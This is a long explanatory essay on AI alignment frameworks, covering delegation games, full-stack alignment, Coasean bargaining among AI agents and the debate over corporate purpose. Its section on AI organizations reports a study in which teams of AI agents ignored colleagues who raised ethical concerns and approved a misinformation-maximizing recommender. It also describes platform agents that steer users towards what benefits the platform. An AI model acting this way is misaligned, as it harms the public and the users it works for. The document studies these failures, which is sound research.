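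Companies' incentives only partly follow this division. Customers reward developers for fixing failures they notice, but not necessarily for preventing a rare disaster, so companies may also neglect parts of the single/single problem. Companies that sell teams of agents have good reason to study single/multi delegation, but multi/multi delegation has no obvious customer.

Some researchers would still put single-operator alignment first. Critch and Krueger themselves call it "the first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI systems into society safely.

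Another reply is that solving the single/single problem would also solve much of the problem for larger numbers of people and AI systems. The same methods could make an AI system serve an organization, and organizations already deal with one another through contracts, courts and markets. AI systems could also represent individuals within these institutions. Someone with this view can accept that conflicts between people matter a great deal and still ask what computer scientists could do about them that diplomats and legislators could not.

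Solving the simplest case is a prerequisite for solving the others, but that doesn't settle how to divide the effort among them. If copies spread as quickly as the multiplicity thesis predicts, there will be little time to start on the other cases once the simplest is solved. Those cases also include plainly technical problems, such as shutting down many systems at once, or telling whether two AI systems failed because they disobeyed their owners or because they failed to cooperate.

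### Two obedient systems and two losers

Sourbut and colleagues study that last problem with delegation games, in which several principals each delegate to an agent and the agents then interact. A control problem occurs when an agent doesn't act as its principal would like, and a cooperation problem occurs when the agents don't work well together. Either problem can come from the agents' goals (alignment) or their skill (capability).

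They illustrate this with two self-driving cars that can take the motorway or a road along the beach:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | The car takes the motorway, but its passenger prefers the view. | The car miscalculates the best route. |
| **Cooperation** | Each car wants the motorway to itself. | The cars can't plan or communicate well enough to avoid a jam. |

Two cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car alone on the motorway gets 6, and a car alone on the beach road gets 2. If they share a road, each gets 3 less on the motorway or 2 less on the beach road. Both cars take the motorway and get 3 each. If one took the beach road instead, the average would rise to 4, but that car would get only 2, so neither switches.

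In other games, both principals would be better off if the agents chose differently. Suppose Petra and Luis own neighbouring farms that draw water from the same underground source. Each has an AI system that controls the pumps, and each tells it to earn as much as possible. The table gives invented figures for their yearly profits in thousands of dollars, with Petra's first.

| | Luis's system pumps lightly | Luis's system pumps heavily |
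|---|---|---|
| **Petra's system pumps lightly** | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| **Petra's system pumps heavily** | 80, 20 | 30, 30 |

If Luis's system pumps lightly, Petra's can earn her 80 by pumping heavily or 60 by pumping lightly. If his pumps heavily, hers can earn her 30 by pumping heavily or 20 by pumping lightly. Heavy pumping is better for her either way, and the same is true for Luis. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, both systems therefore pump heavily and each farmer earns 30, though each would have earned 60 if both had pumped lightly. Neither system disobeyed its owner or made a mistake, so improving either one alone wouldn't help.

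The example also shows a gap in Korinek and Balwit's test for social alignment. An AI system fails that test only if it chooses an option that society generally agrees is worse than another available one. Suppose society consists of the two farmers, and agreement means unanimity. If Luis's system pumps heavily, Petra's can either pump heavily too, which gives each farmer 30, or pump lightly, which gives her 20 and him 80. The farmers disagree about which is better, so her system passes the test even if it pumps heavily. His passes for the same reason. Yet both farmers agree that the result is worse than if both systems had pumped lightly. Testing AI systems one at a time can miss a failure that everyone affected would recognize.

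### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1. The last column applies them to the farms.

| Measure | What it asks | Farms |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | Does the agent have the same preferences as its principal? | 1 for each |
| Individual capability | How well does the agent do for itself, given what the others do? | 1 for each |
| Collective alignment | How close are the agents' preferences to what would be best for all of them together? | 0.11 |
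| Collective capability | How far do the agents overcome the conflict between them? | 0 |

Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the principal's and the agent's payoffs, after both are rescaled so that the choice of units doesn't matter but the preferences stay the same. Identical preferences are at distance 0 and score 1, while exactly opposite preferences are at distance 2 and score 0.

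Individual capability is the share of the possible gain that an agent achieves. When Luis's system pumps heavily, Petra's system can earn between 20 and 30. Petra's system scores 1 if it pumps heavily, 0 if it pumps lightly, and 0.5 if it tosses a coin to choose between the two.

Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the total, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. The score of 0.11, calculated with the distance measure from the researchers' experiments, is low because each farmer's favourite outcome is the other's worst.

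Collective capability is measured from the worst stable outcome, where "stable" means that no agent could gain by changing only its own choice. For the farms, that outcome has an average of 30, while the best possible average is 60. The systems stay at 30, so they score 0. Pumping lightly on both farms would score 1.

### How much the principals can lose

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best they could have had:

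loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*S* − *S*′) + (1 − CC)(*B* − *S*)] + *R*

Here *n* is the number of principals, *m*ᵢ is the strength of principal *i*'s preferences, and IA and CC are individual alignment and collective capability. *B* is the agents' best possible average payoff. *S* is their worst stable average payoff if they are fully capable, and *S*′ is the same quantity at their actual skill level. *K* is a constant that depends on the distance measure, *r* converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs, and *R* is a remainder.

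For the farms, the first term is zero because the agents share their principals' preferences. *S* and *S*′ are equal because the agents are fully capable, and *R* is zero. That leaves 1 × (60 − 30) = 30, which is what each farmer loses, all of it from the failure to cooperate.

Sourbut and colleagues also prove that such a loss can be almost total. Suppose heavy pumping gains a farmer only 1, whatever her neighbour does. The payoffs are then 60 each if both pump lightly, 21 each if both pump heavily, and 61 and 20 if only one pumps heavily. Both systems still pump heavily, so each farmer gets 39 less than if both had pumped lightly. That loss is 95 per cent of the range between the worst possible payoff, 20, and the best, 61. The percentage approaches 100 as the gain from heavy pumping shrinks.

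Even perfect scores for control and cooperation don't guarantee the best result. Suppose Petra's system measures profits in dollars and Luis's measures them in cents. Each still ranks the outcomes exactly as its owner does. But if the systems cooperate to maximize their combined score, Luis's profits count a hundred times as much as Petra's. They will have Luis pump heavily and Petra lightly, which gives him 80 and her 20, an average of 50 rather than 60. To avoid this, the ratio of an agent's payoffs to its principal's must be the same for every agent, a condition called calibration. This is the old problem of comparing different people's welfare, and it arises here even though both agents are perfectly loyal.

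Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is in general both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. With calibration, the theorem supports the claim that solving all four is sufficient, but doing so isn't necessary in every game. For example, Petra and Luis would have earned twice as much if both pumps had disobeyed their owners and saved water.

The researchers also tested their measures on random simulated games. They varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9, and ran 25 games at each step. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents can coordinate easily in games with only about ten possible outcomes. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, though the theorem's limits became less precise.

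They then tried to estimate the measures from limited observations of 100 random games. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To judge an agent's skill, an observer must know what it could have achieved, and an agent that always plays the same way never reveals this. The observer must also see the agents acting alone and together. These requirements would make it hard to investigate a real failure, because a company could blame bad luck in the interaction when its own system was incompetent.

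These payoffs come from a simulation that leaves a lot out. Each principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. A town that shares the farms' water source would not appear in the calculation. The model also takes the principals' goals as given, so it doesn't cover Petra's reasons for telling her system to maximize this year's profit.

### From a user's wish to quarterly revenue

*Full-Stack Alignment* addresses that question. Its "stack" is the series of institutions between a person and an AI system, and its main example is social media. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommender can't measure that, so it records engagement, such as clicks. The company that runs it tracks daily active users, and investors track quarterly revenue.

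Suppose a woman opens Mark's app to see how her sister is doing, but scrolls through arguments between strangers for an hour. The recommender records an hour of engagement, the company counts one more active user, and the investors receive the advertising revenue. Everyone involved can read these figures correctly, but none of them learns that she barely saw her sister's news.

Information is lost on its way up to investors, who then put pressure on the company below them. If Mark's engineers built a recommender that measured whether people felt closer to their friends, the number of active users might fall. Investors would complain, and Mark might tell the engineers to change it back. Korinek and Balwit would say that Mark wants engagement and society wants something else. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that he wants it partly because of pressure from investors, which suggests that replacing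 him with a kinder manager might not change much.

It gives two other reasons why institutions fail to serve what people value. Some shared goals are hard to express. For example, political pressure leads schools to focus on test scores, and voters then argue about how to raise the scores instead of whether they want creative or well-rounded citizens. Laws and elections also take years to correct a problem, while technology changes much faster.

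The proposed remedy is to give AI systems and institutions "thick" models of value, which record why people want something as well as what they choose. An ordinary ranking of preferences can't distinguish a woman who works late because she loves her job from one who works late because she is afraid of her boss. It also can't represent two groups' reasons for disagreeing about free speech, so a moral argument looks like a difference in taste. Written principles contain more information, but they are often vague, and a moderation system that follows them can ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

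*Full-Stack Alignment* acknowledges that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few people have built one. These models also require someone to decide what counts as a lasting value and what is only a fad or an addiction. The paper's examples, such as love and keeping promises, are easy to classify, but it is harder to classify a man's habit of playing an online game with friends every evening. Even a perfect model of what users value would not by itself give an investor a reason to accept lower revenue.

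### Teams of well-behaved agents

A company can also lose track of values within its own team of AI systems. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with "AI organizations", in which several copies of the same model take on different roles and work towards a common goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they mainly tested.

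The researchers set 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Each scenario drew on a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. One client wanted to expand a regional bank, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. When several agents worked together, they played managers, specialists and interns and emailed one another. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the discussion before writing its proposal.

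The other two tasks involved software:

- A news recommender had to attract as many views as possible, and the data gave false articles more views on average than true ones.
- A hospital system had to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics. It based the ethics score on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how Claude should behave. For the software, the researchers ran the programs and counted the false articles they recommended and the sepsis cases they missed. The researchers converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much higher or lower the organizations scored than single agents, for two versions of Claude.

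| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the organizations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Crowdworkers, rather than ethicists, also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. They gave organizations an average ethics score of 0.38 and single agents 0.72.

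The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager divided the work, and an agent with a narrow task, such as financial projections, did it without thinking about the whole proposal. When some agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximized misinformation. The colleague had developed a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway.

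In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the organizations served the client better and society worse. Shen and colleagues use "less aligned" more narrowly, to mean that the organizations departed further from the developer's published rules. Direct alignment improved if the operator is the client, but got worse if the operator is Anthropic.

The effect depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared for the consultancy and sepsis tasks but was as large as before for the news recommender. A third Claude model, Sonnet 4, showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. The researchers mostly found no gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, but these results are weak evidence that teams are safe, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini was bad at following instructions such as sending emails in the right format.

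### Does alignment carry over from the parts to the whole?

Großmann cites this study to support a general claim that alignment doesn't carry over from individual systems to groups. He also describes a study in which each agent had its own default opinion, and pressure to conform drove the whole population towards the opposite one. In another, agents shared a goal, but private conversations led them to pursue conflicting aims, and the group did worse.

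He admits that these studies define alignment in different ways and that none of them shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned at the start. Agents that behave badly in a group may already have had unnoticed flaws. The farm example avoids this weakness because both systems are perfectly loyal by definition, but it shows only that the problem can occur. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that better training of individual models sometimes prevents it. The evidence supports the more modest claim that developers can't assume a group is aligned because its members are.

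Großmann thinks that aligning groups would only move the problem, because an aligned group still has to deal with people, institutions and other groups, and someone would have to establish alignment again at each level. That is a good argument against certifying a model once and calling it safe everywhere. Großmann doesn't use it to argue against testing individual models, and it would be weaker for that purpose, because it makes sense to test both the models and the larger systems they are part of.

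Others expect existing institutions to absorb most of these effects, because people will still decide how to use AI systems. Großmann agrees that institutions matter but says they also change in response to AI, which can create new risks. A water authority could save Petra and Luis by limiting how much each farm pumps, if it notices the problem before the water runs out.

### The same five cases under each scheme

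Counting people and systems is the best guide to which tests a developer should run before release, because it shows when testing one system alone won't be enough. It is a poor guide to who gets hurt, and the two-level split is better for that. Delegation games help locate a failure once the principals' goals are known, and *Full-Stack Alignment* helps explain where those goals came from. The table classifies five cases under each scheme. Delegation games don't cover the family's robot or the AI consultancy because they have one agent for each principal.

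| Case | Korinek and Balwit | Critch and Krueger | Sourbut and colleagues | *Full-Stack Alignment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted wants fair hiring, but his screener is biased. | Direct and social alignment both fail. | Single/single | Control fails. | The AI system departs from the employer's goal. |
| Mark's recommender polarizes voters, and he is content. | Direct alignment succeeds, and social alignment fails. | Single/single | Control succeeds, and the voters are outside the model. | The company and its investors reward engagement. |
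| A family's robot can't please everyone. | It depends on who counts as the operator. | Multi/single | Not covered | The family can't agree on or express a shared goal. |
| Petra's and Luis's systems pump too much water. | Direct alignment succeeds, and the joint result is worse for both. | Multi/multi | Control succeeds, and cooperation fails. | No institution makes saving water worthwhile for either farmer. |
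| An AI consultancy writes a profitable but unethical proposal. | Direct alignment succeeds if the client is the operator, and social alignment fails. | Single/multi | Not covered | Ethical limits get lost as agents divide the work. |

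## If every AI serves its operator well, does society need anything more?

Petra's and Luis's AI systems pumped too much water because each did what its owner asked. An obvious remedy is to let the two systems negotiate. Both farmers would gain if they both pumped less, so the systems should be able to agree to this and check that the other side complies, even if each serves only its owner and gives no weight to society's interests.

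One can argue that social alignment isn't a separate alignment problem. If everybody has a faithful AI agent, people harmed by someone else's system can send their own agents to negotiate with it. The law, which already forbids fraud and violence, deals with anyone who won't negotiate. Developers would then have to solve only direct alignment. They also wouldn't have to work out what society wants, because each agent only has to know what its own operator would accept.

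### The Coase theorem

This argument comes from the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Economists had usually asked how to restrain a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Coase replied that the harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours harms the factory. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor at work. Stopping the machinery would mean more medical care but fewer sweets, and Coase argued that the decision should depend on which is worth more.

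Lü (2025) points out in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* that Coase never stated his theorem exactly. In the usual version, rational parties will reach an optimal arrangement by themselves if property rights are well defined and there are no transaction costs, such as the costs of finding the other party, negotiating, and enforcing the agreement. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) adds that the parties must know each other's preferences and behave the same whether or not they start with the property right.

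Suppose a workshop earns $600 a month, and its smoke does $900 of harm a month to Nora, who lives next door. A filter that stops the smoke costs $400 a month. Compared with closing the workshop, its owner and Nora are together $200 a month better off if it runs with the filter and $300 a month worse off if it runs without one.

If the workshop has a legal right to make smoke, Nora can pay it to fit the filter, and any payment between $400 and $900 benefits both. If Nora has a right to clean air, the workshop fits the filter at its own expense, because the filter costs $400 and she would want at least $900 to put up with the smoke. The workshop fits the filter in both cases, and the legal right affects only who pays for it.

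Coase showed the same thing with cattle that trample a farmer's crops. If a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops, a rancher who is liable for the damage has to pay $3 to keep it. A rancher who isn't liable gives up the $3 that the farmer would have paid him not to keep it. The steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so he keeps the same number of cattle.

Now suppose negotiating and policing an agreement between Nora and the workshop costs $550 a month. The filter is worth only $500 more to Nora than it costs, so she won't pay for it.

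| | The workshop has a right to make smoke | Nora has a right to clean air |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining is free** | Nora pays for the filter (+$200 in total). | The workshop pays for the filter (+$200). |
| **Bargaining costs $550** | The smoke continues (−$300). | The workshop pays for the filter (+$200). |

With bargaining costs, the law decides whether Nora breathes smoke.

### Cheaper bargains

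Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) argues that AI agents could make that $550 almost disappear. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He expects that negotiations now costing $10,000 in legal fees might one day cost pennies. In his example, a family has a child with asthma, so its agent charges diesel trucks a high price to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent works out whether to pay the family and its neighbours or take another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price.

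Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), explain why this is plausible. Transaction costs come largely from learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and AI agents may be able to do all of this very cheaply. An agent can also run many negotiations at once and continue them for months, because it uses computing power rather than a person's time. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, likewise expects AI agents to negotiate and verify agreements as people's faithful representatives.

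If bargaining cost Nora $5 instead of $550, she would get her filter. Petra and Luis could also save their water, as long as meters showed how much each pumped and a court would enforce the agreement. Cheap bargaining would remove some conflicts between what operators want and what is good for everyone.

AI agents can make hiring worse overall even when each one serves its applicant well. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent can write a customized cover letter for almost nothing, so employers receive far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. The researchers expect some platforms to respond by charging people to post, which would deliberately restore a transaction cost.

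Bargaining also can't protect everyone unless each person affected has an agent that works for her, and direct alignment doesn't guarantee that. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform provides on its own site and which may steer customers towards whatever benefits the platform. Like Dana's assistant, a bowling-shoe agent can serve its operator at its user's expense.

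### Secrets that a loyal agent keeps

So far, we have assumed everyone knows that the filter costs $400 and the smoke does $900 worth of harm. In practice, the workshop may be the only one that knows what the filter would cost, and only Nora knows how much she minds the smoke. The workshop can gain by exaggerating the cost, and Nora can gain by pretending to mind the smoke less than she does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that this problem has no general solution. They consider a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. The valuations are independent, each can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap. No bargaining procedure can then ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider subsidizes it or someone has to take part despite expecting to lose.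 To make honesty worthwhile, the procedure would have to reward both sides for revealing information that weakens their position, and on average these rewards would exceed the gains from trade.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including any that AI agents might invent. Negotiating faster doesn't get round it.

Myerson and Satterthwaite work out the case in which each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the range for Nora and the workshop is $0 to $1,000, even the best procedure produces a deal only when the harm exceeds the cost of the filter by at least $250. In a simple game that achieves this, each side names a price, and if Nora's is higher, they split the difference. A workshop whose filter costs $400 will ask for about $517. If the smoke does Nora $900 worth of harm, she offers $683, and they settle on $600. If it does $600 worth of harm, she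 offers only $483, and the smoke continues even though the filter would have prevented $200 more harm than it cost.

About 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail in this example. They are the least valuable ones, so only 16 per cent of the possible gain is lost. Avoiding that loss would take an outside subsidy averaging about $167 per negotiation.

A faithful agent would bluff for Nora, as she would for herself. If it told the workshop how much she really minded the smoke, their combined result might be better, but her bargaining position would be weaker. Direct and social alignment can therefore conflict within the negotiation meant to reconcile them.

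The theorem has limits. It assumes people value an extra dollar the same however much money they have, and Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is possible if people are averse enough to risk. The result can also fail if the parties can trade any quantity, according to the economics textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*. This matters because a workshop can often reduce its smoke gradually. McAfee (2007) proves in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that people with private information can still get at least half the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

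Competition helps too. An earlier version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many studies showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. But this works for goods that people can buy separately. Everyone on Nora's street breathes the same air, so adding neighbours would increase the number of people who have to agree without adding workshops that compete to sell them clean air.

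### The neighbour who refuses

Krier discusses a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and needs the consent of every homeowner nearby. Suppose nine of ten households would accept $10,000 each and the tenth would accept $25,000, so $115,000 would compensate everyone. The developer would pay up to $200,000. But once nine households have signed for $10,000 each, the tenth can demand as much as $110,000. Every household therefore wants to sign last, and the project may collapse while they wait.

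Krier's solution is a voluntary bargaining club. Each household privately enters the lowest amount it would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same payment for all. He thinks households would do best to answer honestly, since exaggerating wouldn't raise a household's own payment and might prevent the deal.

This works less well if every household can still refuse. The common payment must then be at least $25,000 per household, or $250,000 in total, and the developer turns down the deal. The tenth household also sets the price for everyone, so it may still gain by exaggerating. The club could let a majority accept for all ten, but then the tenth household might have to live beside the building for less than it was willing to accept. Even if the club negotiates as a group, it becomes a single seller facing a single buyer, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's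 problem returns.

Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, so that an absurd demand becomes expensive, and making those who block a project compensate everyone who would have benefited. These measures could deter holdouts, but a household hoping for $110,000 wouldn't volunteer for either, so someone with authority over the whole neighbourhood would have to impose them.

### Who starts with what

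The Coase theorem doesn't address whether a bargain is fair. Suppose Nora can spare only $300 a month. If the workshop has the right to make smoke, it will keep doing so even when bargaining is free, because she can't afford the filter. If she has the right to clean air instead, she will still refuse to give it up for less than $900. Whether the air is clean therefore depends on who started with the right, even though the people and their tastes are the same.

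Krier accepts this and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now. He wants to start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. The government could provide basic agents for people who can't afford one, and some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, could be decided by a vote in which everyone counts equally. Basic agents might not be enough if better ones cost more. Shahidi and colleagues think that if more computing power makes an agent negotiate better, agents' prices could rise with the stakes, although they expect the advantage to level off.

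These proposals are sensible, but before the agents can negotiate, society has to decide who is entitled to clean air and which questions money shouldn't settle. These are decisions about what society wants, which the bargaining argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### People without an agent

Petra and Luis could negotiate a deal that suits them both but empties their water source in 30 years. People who will live there in a century can't make them a better offer. The market gives future people some protection, because a farm with water sells for more than one without, so the owners have a reason to conserve it. But this reason is weaker the further away the loss is. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, an owner would pay only about $7,600 today to prevent a loss of $1 million in 100 years. Things that nobody owns, such as the climate, have no such protection.

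An AI agent could negotiate on behalf of future generations, but someone would first have to appoint it, decide what future people are owed, and give it something to bargain with.

Bargaining also fails with people who want to do harm. Krier admits that someone who plans to release a pathogen is "not a market participant to be bargained with". He describes an agent's loyalties as nested Russian dolls, with the law on the outside, then the provider's terms of service, then the user's wishes. The state must enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks, so he doesn't claim that bargaining could replace it.

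But existing law may not cover everything that bargaining leaves out. Korinek and Balwit use surveillance as an example. When watching people took a lot of labour, governments watched only important targets, such as suspected serious criminals, so a legal limit on mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI made surveillance cheap, which made new limits necessary. Laws written on the assumption that a harmful activity is too expensive to do on a large scale will have gaps when loyal AI systems make it cheap, and filling those gaps requires a view about what society wants.

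Faithful agents could therefore narrow the gap between direct and social alignment, perhaps by a lot where few people are involved and their rights are clear. But they wouldn't close it unless someone makes rules on society's behalf.

### When does a lower wage count as harm?

The size of the remaining gap also depends on which effects count. The smoke costs Nora $900 and saves the workshop only $400, so together they are $500 poorer. By contrast, if AI systems lower bookkeepers' wages by $10,000 a year, each bookkeeper who keeps her job loses $10,000 and her employer saves the same amount. Economists often treat pecuniary externalities like this one as transfers, which move money between people without reducing the total.

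This treatment assumes complete markets, in which people can trade or insure against everything that matters to them, including risks far in the future. A bookkeeper could have bought insurance years ago against a fall in wages, perhaps from investors who expected to profit from AI. Such trades would already have spread the risk as well as possible, so preventing the fall in wages could not help anyone without hurting someone else.

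Real bookkeepers can't buy this insurance. In 1986, the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that externalities are the norm when information is imperfect and markets are incomplete, according to Krier's summary of their paper. A change in prices then moves money around and also imposes risks on people who could not insure against them.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI will reduce a bookkeeper's wage by $10,000. Her expected loss is $2,000, but she would pay $2,500 to remove the risk because she might lose her house if her wage fell. Her employer, who can easily bear risk, values the chance of saving $10,000 at $2,000. The possible wage cut costs her $500 more than it is worth to him. If the AI system's other benefits are worth less than $500, both could be better off if nobody used it and she compensated him. Insurance at a fair price of $2,000 would eliminate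 that $500 difference.

She can't fix this by bargaining with her employer, because her wage depends on what thousands of other employers do. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a similar result by the economists Beraja and Zorzi, who found that firms automate too much when displaced workers can't borrow enough to get by while they change jobs.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that excessive automation can hurt the firms as well. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker then spends less on what the industry sells, and every firm shares that loss. With their illustrative figures and a wage of $50,000, the firm saves $35,000 before the costs of integrating AI, while the industry loses $17,500 in sales. With ten firms, the one that automates bears only $1,750 of the loss. Each firm then automates 1.9 times as much as would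 maximize their joint profits.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider giving every worker an AI agent to bargain with her employer. The agents could win severance pay, which would reduce the problem, but most of the lost sales fall on rival firms that aren't part of the negotiation. An agreement among all ten firms would solve the problem, but each firm would do better by breaking it. They conclude that even free negotiation wouldn't help. That conclusion is too strong if AI systems make it possible to monitor automation and courts enforce the agreement, though a firm could still profit by refusing to sign.

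A more serious limitation is that the model covers only one industry. In its basic version, owners spend none of their profits in that industry. If they spend them elsewhere, other industries gain at least some of what this one loses, so part of the loss is a transfer. The researchers report that too much automation remains when owners spend some of their profits within the industry, but this result doesn't measure how much the whole economy loses.

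Korinek and Balwit in effect count every price effect, from lower wages to a rival's lost customers, and let society decide which ones matter. A narrower approach would count only direct effects, such as smoke and deception. Social alignment would then be a much smaller problem, and bargaining and existing law could deal with more of it. But the narrower approach is hard to justify on efficiency grounds, because Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that price effects can also cause real losses. Their result doesn't show which price effects are large enough for a developer to worry about.

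Society may also object to a transfer that doesn't reduce the total number of dollars. If bookkeepers are poorer than their employers, a Rawlsian would care about the fall in wages even if every dollar the bookkeepers lost went to someone else. So would a utilitarian who thinks a dollar does more good for a bookkeeper than for her employer.

Even on the broad view, it is unclear what an individual AI system should do differently. One firm's bookkeeping software hardly affects wages, and if it refused to do the accounts, the customer would buy a different program. A society that wanted to protect bookkeepers would have to change the rules for all such systems or support the bookkeepers' incomes directly.

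## What did the debate over corporate purpose say about agents who serve only their owners?

Company managers are agents too, and lawyers and economists have argued since the 1930s about whether they should serve anyone besides the owners. Shareholder primacy is the view that managers should run a company only in its shareholders' interest. Supporters of stakeholder governance want managers to weigh the interests of workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well. The two views resemble direct and social alignment, but some of the arguments for them depend on managers being human.

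### Trustees for whom?

By the 1930s, large American companies had thousands of shareholders who took no part in running them. Adolf Berle, a law professor, worried that managers were using this freedom to enrich themselves. In 1931 he argued that managers hold all their powers in trust, to use "for the ratable benefit of all the shareholders", in the words that TriplePundit's *Benefit Corporations Deep Legal Roots* (2015) quotes. ("Ratable" means in proportion to their shares.)

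Another law professor, E. Merrick Dodd, replied in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (1932). He also wanted to stop managers from pocketing profits, but he thought the law permits business mainly because it serves the community. Railways, for example, already had to charge reasonable rates even when they could have charged more. Dodd quoted Owen Young of General Electric, who saw himself as a trustee for the company's shareholders, its nearly 100,000 workers, and its customers and the public.

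Dodd also argued that only managers are in a position to act on a large company's social responsibilities. The owner of a bakery may pay her staff more than she has to because she thinks it is right, but the owners of a large company may never have seen its factories. If the law forbids managers to make such choices, nobody can lawfully accept the responsibilities that the public expects of the company, and the state has to impose each of them.

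He argued that the law should allow managers to try this, but admitted it might not work. Less scrupulous competitors might make it impractical, and serving groups with conflicting interests might be an impossible task that gave managers "dangerous powers". He also saw that managers had a selfish reason to call themselves everyone's guardians, because the public might otherwise give that job, and some of their power, to somebody else.

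Berle (1932) agreed that the heads of large companies had come to resemble a government, but he saw no way to make them govern well. He argued that if the law weakened their duty to shareholders, their power would be practically absolute and they would use it for themselves. He wanted to keep the duty until someone could offer a "clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". Relaxing it sooner would mean handing over power with "a pious wish that something nice will come out of it all". He added that protecting investors already protected much of the public, because at least half the population depended on company securities, counting families and people with life insurance or savings accounts.

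Berle and Dodd disagreed less about the goal than about what to do while nobody could enforce it. By 1954 Berle thought the law had moved to Dodd's position. But *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026) says that American law has always required the modern business corporation to serve its shareholders, though it acknowledges that some scholars would disagree.

### Spending other people's money

The best-known defence of shareholder primacy is the economist Milton Friedman's *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits* (1970). It describes an executive as the owners' employee, who must run the business as they wish. Owners usually want as much money as possible, but people who found a hospital want it to treat patients, and its manager should pursue that goal.

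Suppose an executive spends $1 million more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies. If dividends fall, he has spent the shareholders' money. If prices rise or wages fall, he has spent the customers' or the workers'. Friedman says the executive is in effect imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it. Governments do this under the control of elections, legislatures and courts, but nobody elected the executive. He may also not know how to spend the money well, since someone who is good at running a company doesn't necessarily know how to fight inflation.

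Some people think problems like pollution are too urgent to leave to politics. Friedman replies that these people have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get their way by undemocratic means. He doesn't object to a sole proprietor who sacrifices profit for a good cause, because she spends her own money.

Friedman's doctrine requires companies to stay "within the rules of the game", which he explains as open and free competition without deception or fraud. Elrick and Thies trace this wording to 1962 and point out that the blunter phrase people remember was a newspaper headline. Elsewhere in the 1970 article, Friedman says that executives should also respect the rules embodied in "ethical custom", but he doesn't say what it forbids.

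A company that pollutes as much as the law allows is following these rules, so its neighbours are safe only if the legislature has set the right limit.

### One objective or several

Jensen and Meckling's 1976 paper explained why owners have to watch their managers. Suppose a founder owns her whole company and wants a $1 million private jet. She buys it only if it is worth that much to her. If she sells 80 per cent of the shares, she bears only $200,000 of the cost, so she will buy the jet even if it is worth $300,000 to her. Investors foresee this and pay less for the shares, which gives her a reason to accept monitoring. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on agency theory the cornerstone of modern corporate finance.

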